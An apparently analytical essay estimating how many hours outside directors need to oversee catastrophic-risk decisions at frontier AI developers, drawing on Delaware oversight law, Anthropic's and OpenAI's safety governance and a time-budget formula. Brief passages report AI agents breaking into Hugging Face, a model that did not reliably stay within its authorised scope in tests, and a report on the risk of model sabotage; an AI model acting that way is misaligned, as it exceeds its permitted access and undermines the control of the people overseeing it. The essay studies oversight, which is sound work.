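# How many hours outside directors need to oversee catastrophic-risk decisions at a frontier AI developer

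## What the time budget measures

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of" its board. At a large company, executives do most of the managing under the board's direction. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest transactions and watches how the executives handle the rest. Delaware's rules matter here because many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there.

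An outside director (also called a non-executive director) is a board member who is not an employee of the company and serves part-time, often alongside another job or seats on other boards. Outside directors read the evidence about a product in papers sent before a meeting and have to reach a view in hours, while an executive who has spent months on the product knows that evidence from daily work.

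At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, some of those papers concern catastrophic risk. This is the risk of the most severe harms from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of control over AI systems. The time budget compares the hours one outside director needs each year to oversee that risk with the hours the director has for it.

Boards split their work among committees. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, and these committees usually handle matters such as audit or executive pay. A safety committee is a board committee that oversees the safety and security of AI models. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes one with four members, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. Company leaders brief the committee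 on safety tests for major releases, and together with the full board it can delay a launch.

Oversight relies on a few kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

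A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk that all its models pose together. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the company promised one every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain that it overlaps with a system card on threats, test results and safeguards, but also gives an overall judgement of the risk and the company's reasons for carrying on. A director can use a system card as evidence about one model, while a Risk Report is closer to an argument that a board could accept or reject.

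Board papers at these companies are not public, so the time budget is based on published documents instead. This weakens any estimate, because management may send directors a ten-page memo in place of a long system card, or a diligent committee may ask for far more than is published.

### The legal minimum

Courts require directors to try to oversee the company, but neither Section 141 nor any of the leading rulings sets a minimum number of hours.

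The modern version of directors' duty of oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, paid out roughly $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. A 1963 ruling had found that directors need not set up a system of "espionage" over staff they have no reason to suspect. Chancellor Allen, approving a settlement, declined to read that as permission to have no reporting system. He said directors must try in good faith to make sure a system exists that gives them timely and accurate information, but he left the level of detail to the board's business judgement.

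He also set a very high bar for liability. A claim requires bad faith, which only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show. The Delaware Supreme Court later repeated that test in an appeal where the stockholders conceded that no warning signs had reached the directors.

For two decades, it seemed that almost no director could breach this duty. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria had spread through the company's plants and three people had died. According to the complaint, the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, and the board's minutes for those years contain no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular meeting time for the subject, and no rule requiring management to report on it. A lower court had dismissed the suit because it understood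 the plaintiff to be challenging only how well the controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for overseeing food safety. The law firm Jones Day, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), read the decision as a firmer statement of the existing duty for risks central to a business, rather than a major change in the law.

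*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021) is the ruling that covers directors' time in the most detail. It followed two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the board had no regular agenda slot for it. The directors' first call after the first crash was optional. The audit committee gave the crash only parts of five-minute blocks, and used that time to discuss supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues. In February 2019 the board formally put off any investigation of its own, and the second crash came weeks later. The court found that the directors had "passively accepted" what management told them, and let the main claim go ahead.

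The court took these allegations as true to decide whether the suit could proceed, and they were never proved at trial. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that the board agreed to settle for $237.5 million.

None of these cases involved AI. A Delaware court would probably treat catastrophic risk as central to a frontier AI developer, as food safety was to Blue Bell, because the developer's business is its models. But that is open to doubt, because both product-safety rulings relied on the fact that outside regulators already policed the risk. The rules for frontier AI are much newer, though Williams and Freund note that California, New York and the European Union have now all based laws on the companies' safety frameworks.

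Directors have a duty to monitor, but they also have a right to rely on others. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection extends to outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes that the matter is within their competence. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that good faith is the difficult requirement. A director who keeps relying on the chief executive's word after newspapers have reported a fatal defect presumably has a weaker claim to good faith than one who relied on it before the reports.

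A director who is not on the safety committee has the right to rely on its report, so the few directors on the committee do most of the oversight work. Their hours are therefore the ones worth estimating.

The legal minimum is low. Mondaq's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* stresses that Delaware courts do not grade a monitoring system's effectiveness after the fact. As one example of what a court has found adequate, the Caremark settlement called for a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice. Assuming two-hour meetings, four would take each member eight hours a year, plus preparation. A board could meet the legal standard without knowing whether a particular model was safe to release.

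### Three depths of oversight

A single release best shows how much more than the minimum a director should do. Suppose management wants to launch a model next week, and the staff's tests put it just below the level at which the safety framework would require stronger safeguards against biological weapons.

Process oversight, the lightest depth, means checking that a sound procedure exists and that people followed it. The director reads management's summary. She checks that the staff ran every test the framework calls for on the version the company is about to ship. She also checks who signed off, and whether anyone who objected had a way to reach the committee. She leaves judging the quality of the tests to the people who ran them.

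At the middle depth, informed challenge, a director knows the main evidence well enough to question management's conclusion. She reads the parts of the system card that describe a result as "just below" a cut-off. At the briefing, she asks how the testers chose the cut-off, how hard they tried to draw the dangerous capability out of the model, and whether outside testers got the same result. She must be able to follow the answers.

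Independent review is the deepest level of oversight. The director reads the whole system card, the test reports behind it and whatever outside testers wrote, and decides for herself whether the model is below the risk threshold before she hears management's view. Most outside directors would need a technical adviser to do this properly.

Boeing's history gives a feel for what each depth could catch. According to the complaint, the company's internal analyses found that a fault in MCAS, the 737 MAX's new flight-control software, could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The analysts assumed a response within four seconds and so rated the danger as close to inconceivable. A director doing process oversight would have confirmed that a safety analysis existed and that certification was on track. Informed challenge might have produced the question of what the reassuring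 rating rested on, provided the summary gave any hint that it rested on something. Independent review would have put the two numbers in front of the director. (The real board, on the plaintiffs' account, saw none of this.)

### How deep a director should go

One view, which has good legal support, is that directors should oversee a process and not read technical evidence. In Caremark the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that the duty to stay informed cannot require detailed knowledge of every part of a company, because no large organisation could work that way. Chancellor Allen quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who described directors as general advisers and "not specialists like lawyers or doctors". Allen added that making it hard to hold directors liable helps stockholders, since good people would otherwise refuse to serve.

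A part-time director who spends an afternoon reading a system card is unlikely to find an error that the full-time evaluation staff missed, and may come away more confident than she should be. Her hours might be better spent making sure that staff who find errors can report them to the board.

On the opposing view, a committee that can delay releases has to decide whether to delay each one. If its members cannot judge the case for release, management makes the decision and the committee only records it. The published documents do not remove this problem, since the company writes them. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that Risk Reports get independent review only under narrow conditions.

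Advocates of deeper reading can cite the Delaware Court of Chancery's Boeing ruling as decent support for informed challenge, at least after a warning sign, but not for independent review. The court faulted the directors for failing to question management's position once the press had contradicted it. It never suggested that they should have read engineering analyses. It listed a committee, a schedule and a reporting rule as missing, all of which are matters of process.

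Much of the disagreement is about whether bad news reaches the board without directors having to look for it. At Blue Bell and Boeing, on the facts alleged, management had alarming test results and complaints, while the board received a more favorable account. Process oversight looks much safer when a company has a channel that management does not control, such as outside testers who report straight to the committee. If everything the board sees passes through the people who want to launch, a check on procedure will tend to find no problems, regardless of what the model can do.

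Process oversight therefore seems inadequate for a board that can stop a release, while neither the law nor common sense requires a part-time generalist to review every launch independently. Informed challenge is the most defensible standard for ordinary use, though this is a judgement and many experienced directors would set a lower standard. An estimate of the hours should cover all three depths, because depth is likely to affect the total more than any other factor.

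### The formula

The hours that one director needs in a year, H, are:

H = F + Σ n × (p × L / v + b + d) + I

F is fixed yearly learning, the hours a director spends keeping up with the technology and the company's safety framework regardless of how many decisions arrive. The sum runs over types of event, such as model releases and Risk Reports. For each type, n is the number of events in the year. L is the length of the document in words, p is the share of it that the director reads, and v is the reading speed in words per hour, so p × L / v is the reading time. The formula adds b, the hours of briefing and questions, and d, the hours of deliberation among directors. I is incident work, mainly incident reviews, in which the board examines a safety failure, its causes and the repairs.

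H is useful only when divided by A, the hours of yearly board time a director has left for catastrophic risk after other board business. If the result is above 1, the director doesn't have enough time to do the job at the chosen depth. If it is below 1, the director has enough time but may still use it badly.

This example uses invented, round numbers. A developer releases six models in a year, each with a 60,000-word system card, and issues two Risk Reports of 30,000 words each. The director reads 12,000 words an hour, spends 20 hours on yearly learning and 10 on incidents, and has 100 hours available.

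At the informed challenge depth, suppose the director reads 40% of each document and spends an hour on briefing and an hour on deliberation. Each release then takes 4 hours, including 2 of reading, so six take 24. Each Risk Report takes 3 hours, so two take 6. The total is H = 20 + 24 + 6 + 10 = 60 hours, or 0.60 of the time available. The calculations for the other two depths use the same company and director.

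| Invented figures | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share read (p) | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Briefing and questions per event (b) | 0.5 h | 1 h | 3 h |
| Deliberation per event (d) | 0.5 h | 1 h | 2 h |
| Hours per release | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Hours per Risk Report | 1.25 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Hours in the year (H) | 41.5 | 60 | 105 |
| H divided by A | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

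With the same workload, the same director goes from comfortable to overcommitted solely because people expect more of her. The time she needs for work tied to events rises from 11.5 hours to 75. Halving her reading speed at informed challenge would add only 14 hours to the year.

The structure of the formula is better evidence than the invented numbers, which cannot show that real boards behave like this. The share of the material a director reads can plausibly vary tenfold between one who checks the procedure and one who reads everything, while two careful estimates of reading speed would probably be within about a factor of two of each other. Depth of review also multiplies the effect of the number of events, so six extra releases would add 9 hours to this director's work at process oversight and 60 at independent review.

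The example probably understates the gap, too. It keeps the hours for yearly learning and incident work the same, though a director who wants to reach her own conclusions would need more of both. It also assumes the system card is the only evidence. If the test reports behind each card brought the reading to 180,000 words per release (again an invented figure), independent review would take 165 hours in the year.

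Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before the company deploys models above a certain capability level, and they class this among commitments that would be relatively cheap. That may well be right for the company, but each sign-off would take a director with the hypothetical workload above either an hour and a half or ten hours, depending on what she takes her signature to mean.

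## Which decisions reach the board, and how often

Directors can easily fit in a ten-hour sign-off once a year, but doing one every month would be a heavy burden. The number of events in the formula, n, depends on how many safety decisions a developer makes and how many of them must go to directors under its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough for a rough count of both. At Anthropic, two executives make the main safety decisions and then send the board the papers, while at OpenAI a board committee can stop a release.

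### What Anthropic sends its directors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Under it, staff experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any training or release that depends on it can go ahead. They then share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect most of the directors.

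An Anthropic director normally reads a Risk Report after management has approved it. The board keeps its general authority over the company, so a majority of directors could still overrule the chief executive. But the procedure never requires them to approve or reject a decision, so they would have to reverse one already made, which is harder for part-time directors than withholding approval.

The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little risk because other developers' models impose much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who judges what counts as a major role, but it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so management would probably decide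 whether the board gets a vote. A director could check that judgement only by reading the report closely enough to see how much its conclusion depends on the risk from competitors' models.

The exception could become common. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February because it no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. The company argued that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Marginal risk analysis uses much the same reasoning. If the absolute risk from Anthropic's models rises, the company may find it hard to write a Risk Report that doesn't rely on marginal risk analysis.

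The board also approves every change to the policy, in consultation with the trust. Each quarter it gets an update on staff reports of possible breaches, including reports the company could not substantiate. The company promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Directors also get the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for improving its safeguards. The company consults them when it chooses outside reviewers.

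This list doesn't include individual releases. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant ones, and Risk Reports come out on their own schedule. Under this policy alone, Anthropic could release several models between two Risk Reports without briefing its directors on any of them. A board probably wouldn't accept that for a flagship model. Releases therefore belong in the count, but for Anthropic this assumes board involvement that the policy doesn't require.

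Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Reuters, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), reported that Anthropic's board, too, now has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The July policy assigns the board's duties to the whole board and doesn't mention a committee. Presumably these two directors will do most of the reading and the others will rely on them, as Delaware law allows. Two members have little room to divide the work, because if one skips a report, only the other will have read it.

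### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust receives the same Risk Reports as the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees, and the trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined, and said that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had also joined.

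Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, expanded the trustees' formal role in risk decisions. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, they approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. They still cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors they elect.

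People disagree about how much of a check this is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the whole arrangement.

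Trustees are not directors, so the time budget excludes their hours. They are independent and also read each Risk Report, but a director would be unwise to treat their silence as a reason to read less. Delaware law lets directors rely on certain people, and a trust that elects the directors is not obviously among them. The trust may even add to a director's work, because the board has to consult it on every change to the policy.

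### OpenAI's committee and its power to stop a release

At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the for-profit company that builds the models. The two have separate boards with nearly the same members. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

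Several of those conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even for a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests.

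The committee can halt a model that passes its thresholds, so a member needs some view of the model itself. If the thresholds decided every case, overseeing the process would be enough.

Kolter, the chair, has more to do than the other members, so an estimate of an ordinary member's hours will be too low for him. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on AI safety and security.

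Delaware imposed similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

Some information about how often the committee has used its power is public. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had ever halted one. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information before a final review had delayed models many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes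 the transcript.

The informal delays matter more for the time budget than the two formal ones. A committee that often asks for more data before its final review seems to be practising informed challenge, and each request probably brings another round of reading. Kolter's evidence also suggests that some form of review before release is routine, but it is unclear whether this covers every model or only the major ones. OpenAI described the committee's briefings in 2024 as covering major models.

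The Decoder listed four committee members in 2024: Kolter, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026, which makes five if the others have all stayed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano said he hoped to provide expertise, and he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He may also fill the second nonprofit-only seat that the attorneys general required. Not For Private Gain had just complained that OpenAI had not named anyone for it.

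The group's more serious complaint is about the scope of the approval right. OpenAI has not published the contract behind it or explained which company actions count as relating to safety and security. On a narrow reading, the committee approves flagship releases and little else. A broad reading would add decisions to restart training, test a dangerous model in a new way, or use a model inside the company before releasing it. The memorandum supports the broad reading, since it describes the committee's task as overseeing safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. But management may prefer to bring the committee only what the committee has asked to see, and a part-time committee may be happy with that.

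With enough staff support, the committee could manage a broad remit. The company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the committee does not start from raw test results. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff of its own to help the committee question those judgements.

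### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is one page long and has four layers:

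1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. A director who takes this duty seriously has to follow each problem until the company fixes it, which takes longer than noting a report at one meeting. However, National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

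Reuters, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (The Standard), reported that the signatories agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They would "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting, whereas the Accord had listed xAI.

For Google, Meta and xAI, the Accord is the best-documented commitment on how their boards will oversee frontier AI. Press accounts do not name the directors who will serve or mention any power to stop a release. This is too little information to count the decisions that reach these boards, so the yearly figures cover only Anthropic and OpenAI.

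Anthropic's new committee seems well suited to the fourth layer. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, while the company that trains and sells the models has its own board. OpenAI could treat the existing committee as good enough, or it could give the task to the company's audit and risk committee, one of three committees it promised California it would set up. With the second option, two sets of directors would receive overlapping reports, although some people might sit on both committees.

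### What 2026 brought

The table lists decisions from 2026 whose date or month is public. It leaves out many smaller releases, and neither company has published a list of what went to its directors.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Release |
| February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, with a report on the risk of sabotage by the model | Release |
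| February | Anthropic | First Risk Report | Risk Report |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Policy version 3.0 | Framework revision |
| 2 April | Anthropic | Policy version 3.1 and a revised Roadmap | Framework revision |
| 29 April | Anthropic | Policy version 3.2 | Framework revision |
| May | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Framework revision |
| 26 May | Anthropic | Policy version 3.3 | Framework revision |
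| 8 July | Anthropic | Policy version 3.4 | Framework revision |
| August | OpenAI | Pause of some work on GPT-6 Astra | Training decision |
| August | OpenAI | Wider slowdown in training | Training decision |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restart of its largest training run | Training decision |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra begins to roll out | Release |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Decision to shelve |
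| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Release |

Anthropic's five policy versions varied widely in how much they changed. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, while the company described the changes in 3.1 as mostly clarifications. But the amount of new text is a poor guide to how much a revision should matter to a director.

One example is the threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI systems could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic redefined it in version 3.1 of its policy and again in 3.4. Under the July wording, the company would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable," which can oblige Anthropic to bring in outside reviewers and, in some circumstances,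 to delay development.

The July revision therefore changed when some of Anthropic's strongest obligations begin. A sensible argument for the change is that if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, progress may not be about to accelerate out of control. The obvious worry is that the company found its threshold hard to apply and rewrote it as its models improved. A director could have read the new wording in minutes, but she had to understand both points to cast an informed vote.

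Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not changed its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025, so the document omits the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The group considers the new framework weaker, partly because it largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and not those it uses only internally. On 18 August OpenAI promised to update the Preparedness Framework as well, but for now committee members have to keep track of both frameworks.

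In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, a model that it said might have critical cyber capabilities. It also slowed training more widely, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

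Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these choices the committee made, approved or only heard about. Executives usually pause when something has gone wrong and the reason for pausing is plain, so a director has little to add. Directors can add more to a restart decision, which depends on whether the repairs are good enough, because management has commercial reasons to think they are. If the committee's approval right covers development, as the memorandum suggests, a restart should need its approval.

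### Releases that raise the ceiling

Some releases deserve more attention than others. A new model may be a cheaper or faster version of one whose dangers the company has already studied, in which case the old analysis still covers it. Other models are capable enough to raise the company's risk ceiling, so the company has to assess the danger afresh.

Anthropic's policy similarly requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. A similar duty applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally, so a ceiling-raising decision can reach directors without a public launch. At OpenAI, the clearest sign of such a decision is a model that reaches a new level in the Preparedness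 Framework.

A director who looked only for crossed thresholds would have treated the release of Claude Opus 4.6 as routine. Anthropic (2026) said in its public log of policy updates that the model fell short of the AI research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a sabotage report, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

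OpenAI's releases are easier to sort. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first launch it had handled that way. Astra then became its first model to reach "Critical", the top level. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November, is harder to place. It may be no more capable than Astra, but it is made for cybersecurity, the field in which Astra reached that level. It seems safer to count it as ceiling-raising, because the danger depends on who can use a capability as well as on how strong it is.

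Under Anthropic's rule, a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, might never trigger a separate risk analysis, even if the final one were far more capable than the first. This is because a system card counts as a public risk analysis, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. The next Risk Report limits the problem, since it covers all publicly deployed models and appears within six months. Management also decides which releases count as minor, so a director who sees only the major ones should at least ask for a list of the others, with a sentence of explanation for each.

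### The yearly count

Each cell gives the low, central and high number of events. The central number is for a year like 2026, the low number is for a quieter year in which the company brings less to its directors, and the high number is for a busier year in which it brings them nearly everything.

| Events in a year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling-raising releases | 2 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 6 | Assumed |
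| Minor releases | 4 / 8 / 12 | 4 / 8 / 12 | Assumed |
| Risk Reports | 2 / 3 / 4 | None | Anthropic's three-to-six-month rule |
| Framework revisions | 2 / 5 / 7 | 1 / 2 / 3 | Central figures from 2026, the rest assumed |
| Regular updates | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 | Quarterly rule at Anthropic, assumed at OpenAI |
| Decisions to pause, restart or shelve | 0 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 5 / 8 | Assumed, partly from OpenAI's public decisions |
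| Total | 14 / 26 / 37 | 12 / 23 / 33 | |

The release figures are the weakest part of the table. They assume one release with a system card every two months in the low case, one a month in the central case and three every two months in the high case, and that a third of releases raise the ceiling. The figures are the same for both companies because there is no good public reason to make them different. Counting a year's worth of both companies' system cards would replace the assumed release totals with real ones, but sorting the releases into major and minor would still take judgement.

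The figures for Risk Reports are more certain. The first report came out in February 2026, so the second was due by August at the slowest permitted pace. At the fastest pace, there would be four in the calendar year. A separate analysis of a single model counts as part of that model's release.

The central figure for Anthropic's framework revisions is the number of versions the company issued between February and July. That number may be high for an ordinary year, because a complete rewrite tends to need corrections soon afterwards. The low figure is two because Anthropic issued one new version in 2024 and two in 2025. For OpenAI, the central figure combines the May framework with the promised update to the Preparedness Framework.

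OpenAI made at least four public decisions to pause, slow, restart or shelve in 2026. The central figure is an assumed five, because companies do not announce every such decision. Anthropic's figure of two is a guess. Its policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, and the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, but neither statement indicates how often to expect a pause.

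Reports under the Accord add nothing to the 2026 count, because the committees' first meetings are due in early 2027. From 2027, the reports might add one to four events a year for each company, with two as an assumed central figure. OpenAI's committee may also receive findings from the four outside groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Those groups began work in November.

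These totals count events rather than meetings. A committee could handle a minor release, a quarterly update and a small policy change in one afternoon, but it would still have to read about each one. The totals exclude incident reviews, which the formula treats separately.

The two central totals are close mainly because they use the same assumptions about releases, but the decisions they count are very different. The only events in Anthropic's column that require a board vote are the five policy revisions, unless a Risk Report relies heavily on competitors' risks. OpenAI's committee, on the broad reading of its remit, could refuse any of the 12 releases and would have a say in all five training decisions.

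A director who only receives reports can skim them, since nothing is held up until she finishes. One who can say no has a stronger reason to read closely, and a launch date usually depends on her answer. But directors with the right to be told about everything may have more to read than directors with the right to approve a few things. Anthropic's directors have the larger total, at 26 events against 23.

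The total depends more on scope than on any other assumption here. If OpenAI's committee sees only ceiling-raising releases, its central total falls from 23 to 15. If management also makes the training decisions without the committee, the total falls to 10. The contract that defines "safety and security" would probably show which figure is closest, and OpenAI could publish it.

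## Reading time

Most events in the yearly count come with a document. Anthropic's published documents give a good measure of length (L in the formula), and research on reading gives a rough range for reading speed (v). The share a director reads (p) depends on how thoroughly she wants to review the document, and its table of contents is enough to convert each level of review into a page count.

### How long the documents are

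Anthropic's system cards from 2026 vary in length by more than a factor of two. The card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 has 145 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319, according to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. (Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Anthropic releases Fable for general use and gives vetted customers Mythos, which has looser safeguards.)

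Other cards are closer to 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) have 213 pages for Claude Opus 4.6, 246 for Opus 4.8, 194 for Opus 5, and at least 210 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are getting longer. The February *Risk Report* (2026) has 104 pages. The August report has 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In April the company also published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers one kind of risk from one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

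| Anthropic document | Pages | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | 319 | Not measured | 88,000 (estimated) |
| August Risk Report | 186 | Not measured | 68,000 (estimated) |
| Opus 4.8 card | 246 | 437,879 | 67,000 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | 210 or more | 391,645 | 60,000 |
| Opus 4.6 card | 213 | 385,353 | 59,000 |
| Opus 5 card | 194 | 342,175 | 53,000 |
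| Sonnet 5 card | 145 | 248,776 | 38,000 |
| February Risk Report | 104 | 248,026 | 38,000 |
| Mythos Preview risk update | 59 or more | 149,925 | 23,000 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Not measured | 61,868 | 9,500 |

The word counts assume 6.5 characters a word, including spaces and punctuation. At 6 characters the Opus 4.6 card would have 64,000 words, and at 7 it would have 55,000, so the conversion could be off by about 8% either way. The character counts also include contents lists, web addresses and a second copy of the headings, which makes them slightly too high. Charts lead to an underestimate of reading time, because they add almost no characters but take time to understand.

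The two estimates are based on page counts. The Fable 5 estimate uses 275 words a page, which is typical of the other cards, and the August estimate uses 367, the average in February's Risk Report.

Page counts alone can mislead. The Sonnet 5 card and the February Risk Report have almost the same number of words, but the card is 41 pages longer because it has more charts and tables. A committee that sets page limits for its papers would therefore encourage management to send denser text.

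These ten documents total about half a million words, and Anthropic published other cards in the same months. All ten are Anthropic's, so they cannot show how much OpenAI or Google writes. Using the same lengths for OpenAI's committee is an assumption, which anyone with a set of OpenAI's system cards could replace with actual word counts in an afternoon.

Directors may also receive more than the public does. Anthropic removes some passages from the published versions to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping people misuse its models. It gives the full text of the Mythos Preview update to internal reviewers and some external ones. A director who wants to challenge the company's conclusion would presumably ask for the full text too.

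### How fast a director reads

The best general evidence on reading speed is psychologist Marc Brysbaert's meta-analysis of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019). Brysbaert found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. They read fiction at about 260, a difference he attributed to fiction's shorter words. System cards contain many long words, so directors probably read them more slowly than 238 words a minute, even before allowing for the difficulty of the ideas.

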